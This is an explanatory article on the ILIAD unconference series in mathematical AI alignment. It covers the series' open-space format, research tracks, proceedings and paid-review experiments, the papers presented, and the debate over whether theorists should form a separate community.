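# The ILIAD conferences and the unconference format in mathematical AI alignment research

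## What the ILIAD conferences are and how they run

ILIAD is a series of five-day conferences on mathematical approaches to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. The first took place in 2024 at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, California. The second, ODYSSEY, was held there in 2025, and the organisers scheduled the third, AENEID, for August 2026. All three are called "unconferences", meaning that participants set much of the programme by proposing and leading sessions themselves.

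Most alignment research today is experimental. Researchers train or prompt a current machine-learning system and measure how its behaviour changes, an approach known in the field as prosaic alignment. Mathematical approaches start with more basic questions, such as what it means for a system to have a goal or a belief, or which of the many solutions that fit the training data a network will settle on, and why. A theorem about such things could cover systems that nobody has built yet, provided its assumptions hold for those systems. The long-running dispute about this kind of work is whether they will.

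Mathematical alignment researchers do not share one theory. A geometer who studies the error surface of a neural network and a decision theorist who studies rational choice may have the same goal but almost no shared vocabulary. If they spend a week in one building, one of them might find a useful idea or collaborator by chance, but it might also be harder for a group to keep working on a single problem. The balance between serendipity and focus depends a good deal on who fills the timetable.

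### Who runs the meetings, and why they started

Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel (2024), in *Announcing ILIAD*, invited "100+ researchers" to come and build scientific foundations for alignment. They called the theme "ecumenical" and the goal "nothing less than finding the True Names of AI alignment". In this community's slang, a True Name is a mathematical definition of a concept such as "goal" that is exact enough to hold under pressure from a powerful optimiser. Iliad, which now runs the series, describes itself in *What is the Iliad Intensive?* (2026) as an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment. It also teaches courses and runs smaller, specialised meetings, such as the one for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University that Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues advertised in *Announcing* (2025).

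*Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), a post about the papers from the first meeting, contains the organisers' fullest case for a dedicated venue. They wrote that before the deep-learning boom, much alignment work happened at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit, and on two online forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Far more safety research now happens at machine-learning conferences and inside companies, but it leans towards near-term concerns and questions that experiments can settle. Abstract and long-term work had no good place in academic journals. The organisers also reported that some academics consider alignment researchers sloppy and ignorant of earlier literature, while some alignment researchers consider academia slow and credentialist. The organisers found "substantial truth" in many of these complaints.

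The organisers argued for holding a conference and publishing from it by pointing to game theory and cybernetics, which they said both gained speed from an initial conference with a journal behind it. They had a different argument for letting the participants run the conference, which is discussed below.

### Dates, sizes and terms of entry

| Meeting | Dates | Size | Format as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
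| ILIAD | 28 August to 3 September 2024 | about 120 attendees | topic tracks plus participant-led sessions |
| ODYSSEY | 25 to 29 August 2025 | more than 100 | participant-led programming |
| AENEID | 3 to 7 August 2026 | 150 to 200 planned | participant-led programming |

The organisers reported the size of the 2024 conference after the event, in *Proceedings of ILIAD*. The range for 2026 is the size they planned for when they published *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID* (2026) to attract applicants. They billed the 2024 meeting as a five-day event, although its dates span seven calendar days.

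Tickets were free each time, and participants could ask for need-based help with travel and accommodation. In 2024 Lighthaven had shared rooms for 60% of participants. This matters because people who sleep on site go on talking after the last session. For the second meeting, the organisers warned in *Announcing ILIAD2* (2025) that they might not be able to support everyone who asked.

Entry is by application. In 2024 the organisers planned to read the applications at the end of June, after the deadline. In the comments under *Announcing ILIAD*, one of them told a disappointed applicant that "we get many more applications than we have spots". Participants may write much of the programme, but the organisers choose the participants and so have some of the influence that a programme committee has at other conferences. If they admit thirty specialists in one theory, there will be sessions on that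 theory.

Tickets are free, so the conferences depend on outside funding, but there is little public information about who provides it. In mid-2025, Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, listed a $200,000 grant to an organisation named Epistea for an "AI Safety Conference". The timing would fit ODYSSEY, but the entry has only that generic title, so the connection is a guess.

### The five tracks of 2024

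A track is a series of sessions on one topic, planned in advance by a named leader. Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel announced five for the first meeting. Four belonged to particular research programmes, which differ widely.

Paul Riechers led the track on computational mechanics, a theory of how systems store and process information, which the physicist James Crutchfield pioneered. The theory groups the possible pasts of a process into "causal states". Two pasts belong to the same state if they give the same probabilities for everything that can happen next. The set of causal states, with the rules for moving between them, is the smallest memory that allows the best possible prediction. The theory applies fairly directly to AI because language models are trained to predict what comes next, and researchers can look inside a trained network for the structure that a good predictor needs according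 to the theory.

Jesse Hoogland led the track on singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning, which draws on statistical mechanics and algebraic geometry. Classical statistics assumes that a model's error, plotted against its parameters, has a minimum shaped like the bottom of a bowl. Neural networks break this assumption because many different parameter settings compute the same function, so the minimum is a region with flat directions and sharp crossings. Watanabe showed that for *n* data points a Bayesian learner minimises roughly *nL* + *λ* log *n*, where *L* is the average error at the solution and *λ*, the learning coefficient, measures the solution's effective complexity. *λ* is half the number of parameters in the classical case but can be far smaller in a neural network. A learner may therefore favour a slightly worse fit with a low *λ* while data are scarce,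 then switch abruptly to a better and more complex solution as *n* grows. Hoogland's organisation, Timaeus, wants to use the theory to work out how training data and architecture determine how a model generalises, according to its funder's grant page, Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025).

Agent foundations, led by Daniel Hermann, is the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason, decide and cooperate. It draws on economics, decision theory, logic, game theory and the theory of rational belief. One typical difficulty is that the textbook agent is outside the world it reasons about, while a real agent is part of that world, is smaller than it, and may meet copies of itself.

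Tom Everitt's track took its name from the Causal Incentives group, which uses causal models to study agents and their incentives. The group draws a diagram with a node for each decision, each chance event and each thing the agent gets rewarded for, and arrows for what influences what. They can then read some incentives directly from the diagram. Suppose a system that recommends articles is rewarded for clicks. If a path of arrows runs from its choice of article through the reader's opinions to the clicks, the system may have an unintended incentive to change those opinions.

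John Wentworth directed the fifth track, "How It All Fits Together", on the field's history and direction. It was the only track designed to span the programmes. The other four gave each programme its own room and leader, which favours focus. Participants could follow all the tracks, one or two, or none.

### How an unconference works

The word "unconference" dates from the late 1990s, but much of the method is older and comes from Harrison Owen, an American organiser of meetings. In *Open Space Technology*, Owen (1992) traces it to an international conference for 250 people that he spent a full year arranging in 1983. Everyone, including Owen, agreed afterwards that the conference had been outstanding and that the truly useful part had been the coffee breaks, which he had not arranged. He began to wonder whether people could meet with the energy of a good coffee break and still get something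 done.

He found an answer in his memory of Balamah, a village in Liberia where he had worked as a photojournalist in the late 1960s. He had watched 500 people there run a four-day celebration without, as far as he could tell, a planning committee. He took four things from the memory: people sitting in a circle, a rhythm of gathering and dispersing, a bulletin board where people post what interests them, and a marketplace where they bring those interests together. He had been running meetings this way since 1985.

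The ILIAD organisers state the rule (participants can propose and lead their own sessions) and leave the machinery out of their announcements. Owen (2020), in *A Brief User's Guide to Open Space Technology*, spelled the machinery out for his own meetings, and unconferences generally use some variation on it:

1. The participants sit in a circle near a long blank wall. The leader names the theme and tells them that the wall is the agenda.
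2. Anyone who wants to discuss something writes a short title on a sheet of paper, signs it, reads it aloud and tapes it to the wall. Whoever posts a topic has to convene the session and record what comes of it.
3. The proposers then pick a time and a place from a list of rooms, first come, first served, and move their sheets to the matching part of the wall.
4. Everybody else reads the wall and signs up for whatever looks interesting.
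5. Clashes follow, and people negotiate. Someone who wants to attend two sessions at the same hour can ask the proposers to merge them or move one. If they refuse, that person has to choose.
6. The leader leaves the room, if only for a cup of coffee, to show that the group is now in charge.

At longer meetings, a few minutes of announcements each morning keep the wall up to date. One rule governs the sessions, which Owen named the Law of Two Feet: anyone who has nothing further to contribute should go somewhere more useful. Walking out, which is rude at an ordinary conference, is a duty here, and it means that dull speakers soon lose their audience.

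Owen reported that 225 tribal representatives and federal, state and local officials used the method in April 1992 to decide how to spend $1.5 billion on roads. They made an agenda of some 52 task groups in under an hour and produced about 150 pages of proceedings in 36 hours. He also reported that 420 participants at a one-day meeting on American education ran some 85 workshops and afterwards rated the effort 9.3 out of 10. Owen was promoting the method and compared neither meeting with a conventional one, and a high rating at the end of an enjoyable day is little evidence of what participants did later. His examples do make it credible that a group as large as ILIAD's can put together a timetable quickly. Owen thought about 20 people was the minimum and knew of groups of 400 that had worked very well.

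Owen recommended the method for groups that are unsure where they stand and where they are heading. He wrote that it wastes time and frustrates people when the goal and all the intervening steps are already clear. Alignment theory as a whole looks like a good fit, since it has several rival starting points and no agreement on which will lead anywhere. The method looks less suited to a team halfway through a proof.

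### From tracks to participant-led sessions

The organisers chose the format because they believe it is "the best way to release the latent creative energies in everyone attending", a sentence they used in both 2024 and 2025. Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel added that participants would have "maximum freedom to direct their own time and energy". They offered no evidence for this belief. They also acknowledged that freedom "can be scary", and said that anyone who found it so could count on plenty of organised sessions.

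A year later, in *Announcing ILIAD2*, the organisers described ODYSSEY without the earlier qualification as an "unconference with participant-led programming" and listed no tracks or track leaders. The well-known participants they had billed as "confirmed speakers" in 2024 were now "confirmed attendees". Computational mechanics, singular learning theory, agent foundations and causal incentives remained topics. The organisers added safety by debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check. The wording for AENEID in 2026 was nearly the same.

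The series was advertised first as a mixed format and later as a pure unconference, but the practice probably changed less than the advertising. The conference's website, preserved in a March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance*, describes ODYSSEY in the past tense as a "multi-track conference". (The wiki's own summary wrongly describes ILIAD as a defence-policy event.) "Multi-track" could mean only that several sessions ran at once. But the organisers also planned featured talks at ODYSSEY for authors whose papers had passed a first round of review, a conventional programme item fixed in advance on the basis of submitted work. In both 2025 and 2026, they also referred applicants to the schedule of the 2024 meeting, which had five tracks, for a sense of what might happen.

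Eight of the eleven speakers named for 2024 also appear on the organisers' lists for 2025, including three of the five track leaders (Riechers, Hoogland and Wentworth). Returning participants can continue conversations from one summer to the next, which helps focus, but it also means somewhat fewer strangers to meet by chance.

Owen would have disliked the mixture of talks and participant-led sessions. He held that talks could come before or after an open meeting, "but never in the middle". However, he also thought the method useless for teaching people an established skill, which is a reason to include talks. A newcomer to Watanabe's theory is in much the same position as someone learning such a skill, and needs several hours of prepared explanation before a participant-led session on the learning coefficient can be of any use.

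## What the conferences have produced

The organisers wanted the conferences to produce papers as well as conversations. In *Proceedings of ILIAD*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Jess Riedel described their plan for a publication that would combine the best features of an academic journal and an internet forum. They thought theoretical alignment work fell between the two.

### Between the forum and the journal

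Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel reported that some academics accuse alignment researchers of sloppiness, reinventing the wheel, hubris and ignoring the strongest criticism of their ideas. Some alignment researchers, in turn, think that academics are slow, avoid the hard problems, hesitate to criticise misleading work in public and cannot give up approaches that have failed. The post gives no examples, but several of these complaints are about who reads a piece of work and how closely.

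At its best, journal review gets an expert to carefully read a manuscript they might otherwise have skimmed, and gets the author to compare it with earlier literature, but it usually takes months. A forum post is public immediately, and anyone interested can respond within hours. The editors of the Alignment Journal, a new publication that grew partly out of the Proceedings, argued in April 2026 that only the most popular forum posts get a deep expert reading. They thought that reviewers at machine-learning conferences were rushed and that the conferences focused too much on short-term capabilities, while workshops filtered submissions poorly and gave academics no formal publication to show an employer. A long proof about idealised agents could therefore easily end up as a forum post that nobody qualified has checked.

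### The first Proceedings

The first issue, published in April 2025, contained nine workshop papers. The organisers said it came out more than eight months after the meeting. They called the delay "silly" and thought two months should be the maximum.

The organisers had randomly assigned each submitter two other submissions to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. This worked especially poorly at ILIAD, where a specialist in causal diagrams might receive a paper on algebraic geometry. The organisers also found it hard to keep a consistent standard, and editing was a heavy burden on people with other priorities.

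The organisers had worried mainly that too few people would submit papers. Enough did, and the organisers judged the overall quality good, though nobody outside the project seems to have assessed it. Nine papers is a modest number from about 120 attendees, but few researchers save their best work for a publication that does not exist yet.

### An experiment with paid review

For ODYSSEY in 2025, the organisers redesigned the review process around researchers' time, which they considered the scarcest resource. They aimed to finish reviews within two months and planned to post submissions publicly during review, so that anyone could send the editor an unsolicited report. A useful report would earn about $200 and an excellent one about $400, whether or not it favoured the paper. Reviewers would start out anonymous, and their discussion with the authors would stay private so that people could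 be frank.

The organisers were flexible about what they would review. In the comments under the post, Riedel said they would ask whether a topic was worth studying and whether any other venue could review it substantially better. They would rather review a worthwhile paper imperfectly than have nobody review it.

The most unusual feature was the reviewer abstract. For about $100 more, one reviewer would write the summary they wished they had read before the paper, and the Proceedings would print it beside the authors' own. Conventional peer review often takes days of expert work, but the public learns only that the paper was accepted. The instructions asked reviewers to describe a paper's deficiencies explicitly instead of calling it weak, so that readers could judge for themselves.

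Much of this went ahead. Longterm Wiki's copy of the conference website links to the submissions on OpenReview, a public reviewing platform. According to the Alignment Journal, a paper received about 2.5 reviews at an average of $300 each, for a total of roughly $850 including the reviewer abstract. The editors had feared disputes between authors and reviewers over the wording of these abstracts, but there were very few.

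The effort to review submissions quickly partly succeeded. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer follow-up questions after the conference. Submissions were due on 25 June and ODYSSEY opened on 25 August, so any review still going after the conference had missed the two-month target.

It is hard to tell whether the money helped. By April 2026 the editors had not yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the scheme, so they had tested a promise of payment combined with a conference deadline. Replies slowed after the deadline, which suggests that the deadline mattered. But the fees were for reports, not replies, so one would also expect the slowdown if the money mattered.

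### Three papers from 2025

*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025), one of the accepted papers, builds on a conjecture from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on alignment theory. The idea behind the conjecture is that if a system has a property far too unlikely to be a coincidence, there is a reason for it that has a short description.

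Suppose a neural network takes 30 inputs, each either +1 or −1, and produces 20 numbers. If it behaves like a random function, each number is negative half the time, so any given input has about a one-in-a-million chance of making all 20 negative. There are about a billion possible inputs, so roughly a thousand of them should make all 20 negative. The chance that none does is around *e*^−1000. Anyone who found a network with no such input would suspect that something in its structure was responsible.

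The conjecture formalizes this suspicion as the claim that there is a fast procedure *V* that takes a network and a hint and either accepts or rejects. For every network with the rare property, some short hint makes *V* accept, but for 99% of random networks, no hint does. ("Fast" and "short" mean that the time and the length grow at most polynomially with the size of the network.) The conjecture allows for mistakes on the remaining 1% because a *V* that never made one would give short proofs for a class of problems that most complexity theorists believe have none. If the conjecture is true, a full explanation of how a network works internally ought to account for surprises of this kind, which gives researchers seeking such explanations a definite target.

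The Alignment Research Center had stated the conjecture for random logic circuits. To restate it for neural networks, John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson needed random networks that behave like random functions, since otherwise the property the conjecture treats as rare might not be rare. They found that very wide networks behave this way exactly when the activation function, which each neuron applies to its input, is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs.

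The reason is how each layer changes the correlation between two different inputs. Each neuron in a wide layer adds up many random terms, so its sums for the two inputs, which we can call *u* and *v*, are approximately normal, with some correlation *ρ*. The average of *σ*(*u*)*σ*(*v*) determines the correlation at the next layer. If *σ* has a nonzero mean *μ*, that average is *μ*² even when *u* and *v* are independent, so each layer puts some correlation back. If *σ* is linear with zero mean, *ρ* stays the same. But if *σ* is nonlinear with zero mean, any *ρ* strictly between −1 and 1 moves closer to zero at every layer, and after enough layers the two outputs are almost unrelated. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a mean of about 0.4, so it fails the test unless one subtracts that mean.

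The result rests on an approximation for wide networks, and Dunbar and Aaronson acknowledged that making the leftover dependence exponentially small might require an exponentially wide network. They took no position on whether their version of the conjecture is true. An anonymous reviewer called the result "a fairly straightforward extension of known results" but a useful one.

Abram Demski's *Communication & Trust* is an agent foundations paper about updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before seeing any evidence. Demski asked whether an agent that uses this theory would ever want to rewrite itself to use a different one. In his model, the agent can send messages to itself at other times, which removes some of the incentive to rewrite itself. He proved that in certain "fair" problems, an agent that expects to follow its own advice never strictly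 prefers to rewrite itself. A problem is fair, roughly, if it penalises a decision procedure only for the decisions it makes. A second theorem gives conditions under which an agent's expectation that it will follow its own advice is self-fulfilling.

Daniel Herrmann, who led the agent foundations track in 2024, signed the reviewer abstract. He wrote that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic". He thought the attempt to define fairness could be useful well beyond this theory, because many ways of evaluating decision theories assume the points in dispute.

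In a paper on scaling laws, Aryeh Brill models how an AI system of limited size might divide its capacity between circuits that each serve one task and circuits that take up more capacity but help with every task. The best division uses only specialised circuits until the system reaches a threshold size, above which a large share of capacity suddenly goes to general circuits. The reviewer, Rif Saurous, pointed out that the model does not include learning and that Brill does not explain why so many general circuits appear at once.

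Prospective readers can learn things from these comments that authors seldom put in their own abstracts. However, the editors chose the three papers to advertise reviewer abstracts, so those papers are not a fair sample of the issue.

### What a list of papers misses

The authors submitted their papers two months before ODYSSEY began, so conversations there could have affected only the revisions. The 2024 meeting might have prompted some of the work, but Demski was continuing a line of research that goes back to 2009, and Dunbar and Aaronson were extending another group's conjecture. The Proceedings also let authors publish the same work elsewhere, so most of it would probably have appeared without the Proceedings. These papers are better evidence of focus than of serendipity, because they show that people with long-running projects come to ILIAD but show very little about what happens to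 those projects there.

A list of papers may not include a chance conversation that changes what someone works on next. In the comments under *Research Reflections*, one of ILIAD's founders was glad the conference had felt productive and said it grew out of a sense that research directions had more in common than people assumed. Another commenter had noticed that the same few tools, such as Bayes nets and category theory, kept turning up in agent foundations, and wondered what could be built from them. Whether or not a hunch like that became a research programme, it would be hard to trace back to a particular conference in Berkeley.

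Some participants tried to make such connections more likely. In July 2025, Kumar asked the members of a mailing list on provably safe AI for problems to present at ODYSSEY (*contributing to an open problems list*). The Alignment Research Center and the causal incentives group had already contributed, and Kumar planned to add problems from singular learning theory and computational mechanics. Such a list lets a mathematician from one programme find a problem in another without first meeting someone who works on it.

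### A journal without a conference

Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, a former research scientist at Australia's national science agency, announced a permanent journal in early 2026. In the comments under their post, *An Alignment Journal* (2026), the team described the ILIAD conferences as a precursor that had let them try new ways of paying reviewers.

The Alignment Journal's editors decided not to attach the journal to a conference, even though the case for the first Proceedings had rested on fields that began with one. They wanted to publish each paper as soon as it was ready instead of once a year. They also wanted reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, whom they would not find among the people submitting to a conference. They thought that artificial deadlines could make reviewing sloppy, and that organising an event would add a lot of work on top of reviewing. These are good reasons to think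 that careful checking of a proof does not need a meeting and may go better without one.

The planned fees, roughly $500 to $2,000 per review, are much higher than ODYSSEY's. One proposed scale starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles that for excellent work and adds $100 for each week the review arrives ahead of a four-week deadline. The editors considered an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable, since a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. Some reviewers, including many government employees and some foreign students, could not take the money.

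In the second half of 2026, the Alignment Journal named eight senior editors and seven advisers, among them Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal that year. It had a year's funding from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and operational support from Iliad. It had just begun inviting selected authors to submit, and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

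Its scope is close to that of the conferences. The editors want claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", and they welcome impossibility theorems and failed attempts at formalisation. They accept experiments that test a theoretical claim, but they will reject reports of findings from inside a network unless there is a formal claim about what such findings can establish. This reserves space for theoretical work, though it could also keep out some of the experimental work that might show the theorists to be wrong.

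### The Intensive and the Fellowship

Iliad has also moved into teaching. *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* (Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2026) describes the Intensive as a full-time, month-long course that runs in person every second month. It is for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. About 20 people helped write the materials for the April 2026 cohort, which met in London. The materials include lecture notes, coding problems and mathematical exercises with solutions, and Iliad has published them for independent study.

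The course has five parts, which cover alignment, learning, the representations inside networks, agency, and safety guarantees and their limits. Students learn most of the theories that had separate tracks in 2024, but in a planned order and with exercises. In a month, the course can give newcomers the background they would need to follow a five-day meeting.

The Fellowship is the research counterpart. Both programmes grew out of a pilot research residency that Iliad ran with PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers from other disciplines. Later in 2026, Iliad announced three more Fellowship cohorts, all starting before the end of the year, because it expected powerful AI soon and wanted to bring people into the field quickly. It said it would select applicants by their estimated mathematical strength.

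## What participants and organisers say

Abram Demski's paper for ODYSSEY grew out of a single conversation at a different conference. In *Research Reflections*, he looks back on a decade in AI safety in which research partnerships started with a sense of common purpose and slowly drifted apart. He blames the immaturity of the field. Researchers have to rely on their own taste to judge their progress, and sooner or later two people's tastes conflict.

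In spring 2025, at the Agent Foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, Demski gave roughly the same talk he had been giving for a year. Afterwards he had an excited discussion about it with Scott Garrabrant, another agent foundations researcher. In hindsight the discussion was not so different from their earlier ones, but this time the ideas felt concrete enough to use, and he developed them into a paper over the summer.

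Writing it changed Demski's view of two of Garrabrant's theories, which he had admired from a slight distance. Cartesian Frames represents an agent and its environment as a table, with the agent's options as rows, the ways the environment could be as columns, and the resulting world in each cell. Finite Factored Sets breaks a set of possible worlds into independent factors and uses them to work out which variables come before which. Both now seemed to Demski like the start of a calculation he wanted to finish. Garrabrant later explained that he had meant something significantly different, so the useful idea came partly from a misunderstanding that no programme committee could have planned. Demski remains interested in both versions.

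This was serendipity, but Garrabrant was already one of Demski's usual colleagues and the conference had a single subject, so it did not depend on a large meeting of strangers. The two had also talked before without the same effect, so it is hard to tell how much the conference contributed. Demski also had several discussions there with Cole Wyeth that brought their views closer together, and he and Wyeth have stayed in touch.

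### What people took home from ILIAD

Demski's account of ODYSSEY is mostly about Sam Eisenstat's paper *Condensation*. Demski had found Eisenstat's thinking about the nature of concepts murky for several years, and the paper clarified some of it. *Condensation* also extends the mathematics of John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that different minds tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. Demski had considered Wentworth's work "interesting" for years, and now he wanted to use it.

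Both ODYSSEY papers treat random variables as objects that one can combine and compare. Demski represented a variable as a way of dividing up the possible worlds, such as into rainy and dry ones. Eisenstat used the more standard definition and specified mappings from one variable to another. Demski concluded that Eisenstat's choice was better and hoped to rebuild his own ideas on it, which might give him one framework for describing agents and for explaining why one set of concepts is better than another. At the conference, Steve Petersen also seemed keen to combine four theories of abstraction, including Eisenstat's, Wentworth's and his own.

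Eisenstat is another of Demski's regular colleagues, so they might have noticed the overlap anyway. ILIAD may have helped mainly by giving them both a reason to write down their ideas by June.

One participant in the 2024 meeting had several times spent months working alone and without funding on the hardest alignment problems, and had burned out each time. Around a fire pit at ILIAD, Wentworth told them part of an argument he later published about why the field rewards easier work. The participant felt "extremely validated", but still felt that funders had failed them.

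Attendees give similar accounts of The Curve, a larger AI conference also held at Lighthaven. For Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve* (2025), the organisers asked a few of the 350 attendees what they had gained. Common answers were new insights and new relationships, though nobody could have predicted the details. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, remembered kneeling by a fire pit with a marshmallow skewer and having two conversations at once. So few replies are weak evidence of what the typical attendee gained.

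People reported tiredness at another event, a London meeting of about 130 people on AI, animals and digital minds. It had a day of talks followed by a two-day unconference, and came straight after a large effective altruism conference. In the comments under *AI, Animals, and Digital Minds 2024 Retrospective*, an organiser said they had been tired enough to skip some events. Other people had also mentioned feeling overwhelmed. The organiser was thinking of holding the next meeting before the big conference, with a day or two of rest in between. ILIAD's five days could be tiring too, but the London case involved two conferences in a row.

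The people who write about ILIAD are self-selected, and they often helped shape it. Demski submitted papers in 2024 and 2025, Wentworth led a track, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel helps run the series. Attendees who could not follow the talks have less reason to write about the conference. None of these three participants weighed serendipity against focus.

### The trade-off in numbers

In the example below, the attendance figures are close to those of ILIAD in 2024 and the Carnegie Mellon meeting in 2026. All the other numbers are invented.

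Suppose each participant has time for eight proper one-to-one conversations a day, or 40 over five days, each with a different person. Suppose also that one in 40 of the other participants would turn out to be a valuable collaborator they had not been looking for.

| | 120 people | 35 people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible pairs | 7,140 | 595 |
| Other people each participant could meet | 119 | 34 |
| Share of them met in 40 conversations | 34% | 100% |
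| Valuable collaborators present, on average | about 3 | 0.85 |
| Valuable collaborators met, if people mix at random | 1 | 0.85 |

The larger meeting has twelve times as many possible pairs, but people who mix at random gain very little from them because they don't have time to meet everyone. The extra 85 people matter much more if participants have some way of finding the right three people. They could use a wall of session titles, which shows what others are thinking about, or a list of open problems like the one Kumar put together before ODYSSEY. A participant who found all three people would do more than three times as well as at the smaller meeting.

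The example assumes that valuable collaborators are equally common at both meetings. They might be more common at a meeting on one subject, since everyone can follow everyone else's work, but they would also be less likely to bring a tool from a distant field.

Six rooms in use for five hours a day hold 150 one-hour sessions in a five-day week, and a participant can attend at most 25 of them. If speakers need the first 20 minutes of each session to explain their definitions to a mixed audience, introductions take up more than eight of those 25 hours. A specialist may find this tedious, but the introductions let a geometer follow the rest of a talk on decision theory.

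If four participants work on a proof together for three hours a day, they put in a substantial 60 person-hours over the week, but each can attend only ten sessions, or one in fifteen. They also have to keep the group together when anyone can leave for a more interesting session.

The four participants would do better to spend the week on sustained work if they already knew which problem to work on and could not easily meet at another time. If they could work together by video call in September, they would do better to spend the week finding people and problems. The case for chance meetings at a conference depends partly on colleagues being able to do focused work elsewhere.

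### A smaller meeting on one subject

The Agent Foundations meetings at Carnegie Mellon are more focused. Iliad scheduled the third for 2–6 March 2026. It was as long as ILIAD but had fewer than a third as many people, and it covered only fundamental mathematical research into agency. Gietelink Oldenziel had also posted the announcement for the 2025 meeting, where Demski had his conversation with Garrabrant.

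With the invented numbers above, everyone at such a meeting could talk to everyone else and still have time to talk to a few people again. These repeat conversations may matter a good deal. Demski had discussed similar ideas with Garrabrant many times before the conversation that changed his research. At a large meeting, a participant trying to meet as many people as possible would have moved on to someone else.

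The drawback is that fewer people get in. In a comment on the announcement, a local student interested in AI safety asked whether they could come even though they did not expect to have anything to contribute. They were told to apply like everyone else because space was limited. A meeting of 35 specialists has little room for someone who mainly wants to listen, even though newcomers are among those most likely to come across an idea they were not looking for.

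### Wentworth's case for a separate community

Participants also disagree about who a theory conference should bring together. On 26 December 2024, about four months after the first ILIAD, John Wentworth published *The Field of AI Alignment*. He wrote that most alignment researchers choose problems because they are easy, like a drunk who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He linked to earlier essays instead of defending this premise, and tried to explain how the situation came about.

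He explained this partly by selection, using the example of two imaginary new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors that people rely on. She correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and moves into governance. Bob spends the same months on safety by debate and gets some small results. Funders can see that Bob is making progress but cannot easily see whether the progress matters, so they keep funding him, and the field fills with people like Bob.

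Wentworth also thought that many researchers flinch from a hard problem when they see no way into it. They then find a reason to work on an easier version, and if someone argues them out of that reason, they find another. He proposed recruiting people who do see a way in, mainly physicists. He wrote that he was picturing the crowd at ILIAD, where most people saw ways into the hard problems and many were making progress. He wanted such people to form a community "mostly-separate from the current field", with more venues of its own, that would encourage their work on the core problems.

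Wentworth explained in the comments that he valued physicists mostly for how much applied mathematics they know. People usually find a way into a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something familiar and borrowing the tools that worked there. This is also a good argument for chance encounters, because participants can borrow tools from whoever is sitting next to them. Wentworth's separate community would therefore need people with a wide mix of mathematical backgrounds, and would be selective mainly about which problems they worked on.

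Wentworth gave little evidence, relying on his own impression of a meeting where he had led a track and listing no results from it. One commenter asked whether he had checked that physicists really make progress on these problems, and whether anything had come out of ILIAD. The first Proceedings appeared the following April. Wentworth had blamed the field's troubles on recruitment through university clubs, which mostly attract undergraduates. A commenter with figures from MATS, a large training programme for alignment researchers, replied that only about 20% of its recent participants had been undergraduates and that about half of those it accepted were working professionals.

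### The replies from ILIAD's own circle

Within days, Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that he was flattered by the praise for ILIAD but ambivalent about seeing it pulled into an "alignment culture war". He shared some of Wentworth's concerns and thought mathematical research was neglected and potentially crucial. But he could imagine many futures in which theory comes too late or cannot produce what is needed, while prosaic alignment works. He thought even a successful theory could succeed only by engaging with mundane, practical work.

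He named mainstream research he valued, including safety by debate, Bob's subject, and sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. He also worried that dismissing such work would antagonise people and make it harder to win support for theory. On interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, the two men agreed more than the tone suggested. Wentworth wrote in the comments that the field might be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

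Gietelink Oldenziel quoted Adam Shai, who works on computational mechanics in neural networks, as saying that people who reject the mainstream approach have to demonstrate a better one, preferably in a concrete model or experiment. Shai valued this more as a check on oneself than as a way to win arguments, since it is easy to fall for a beautiful idea that does nothing. He warned theorists against permanently becoming the "outsider who makes no real progress even if they talk about cool stuff". A week spent mostly among other theorists could make that role more comfortable.

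Vanessa Kosoy, who has her own mathematical research programme in alignment, agreed with Wentworth that theorists need a community. She wanted it to include experiments, as long as they were designed to test theorists' hypotheses, and to engage with the rest of AI safety while staying "sufficiently undiluted". Her caution came from her experience with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had once paid her. She thought it had made important progress but had been something of an echo chamber and, through hubris, had given too little attention to earlier research. She agreed that most contributors should have roughly doctoral-level skills, but did not think they had to be physicists.

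Kosoy wrote that such a community would need, among other things, conferences, training programmes and perhaps journals. Iliad has since built or supported all three, but the organisers have not adopted the separation Wentworth wanted. In *Proceedings of ILIAD*, they wrote about building "a central venue to bridge" the online forums and academia, and ODYSSEY's topics included safety by debate.

One can value prosaic work and still favour some separation. One person replying to Gietelink Oldenziel accepted that such work was valuable but argued that an additional researcher would now achieve more in theory, because far fewer people work on it. Theorists who are always a small minority at other people's conferences may also struggle to recruit and to keep a coherent discussion going. A dedicated meeting can help with both, and participants can still attend mainstream conferences during the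 rest of the year.

Another commenter saw a risk in more focus. Theorists disagree about the core problems, so most of them must be at least partly wrong, and a researcher who refuses to be distracted may spend years on an irrelevant problem or a doomed approach. The commenter guessed that this had done about as much harm in alignment as choosing problems because they are easy to work on. If so, a group benefits from hearing outsiders who do not share its assumptions. *Bending The Curve* (2025), an attendee's account of that conference, describes a much wider mix of attendees, in which people who want faster AI development and people who fear it mostly got along.

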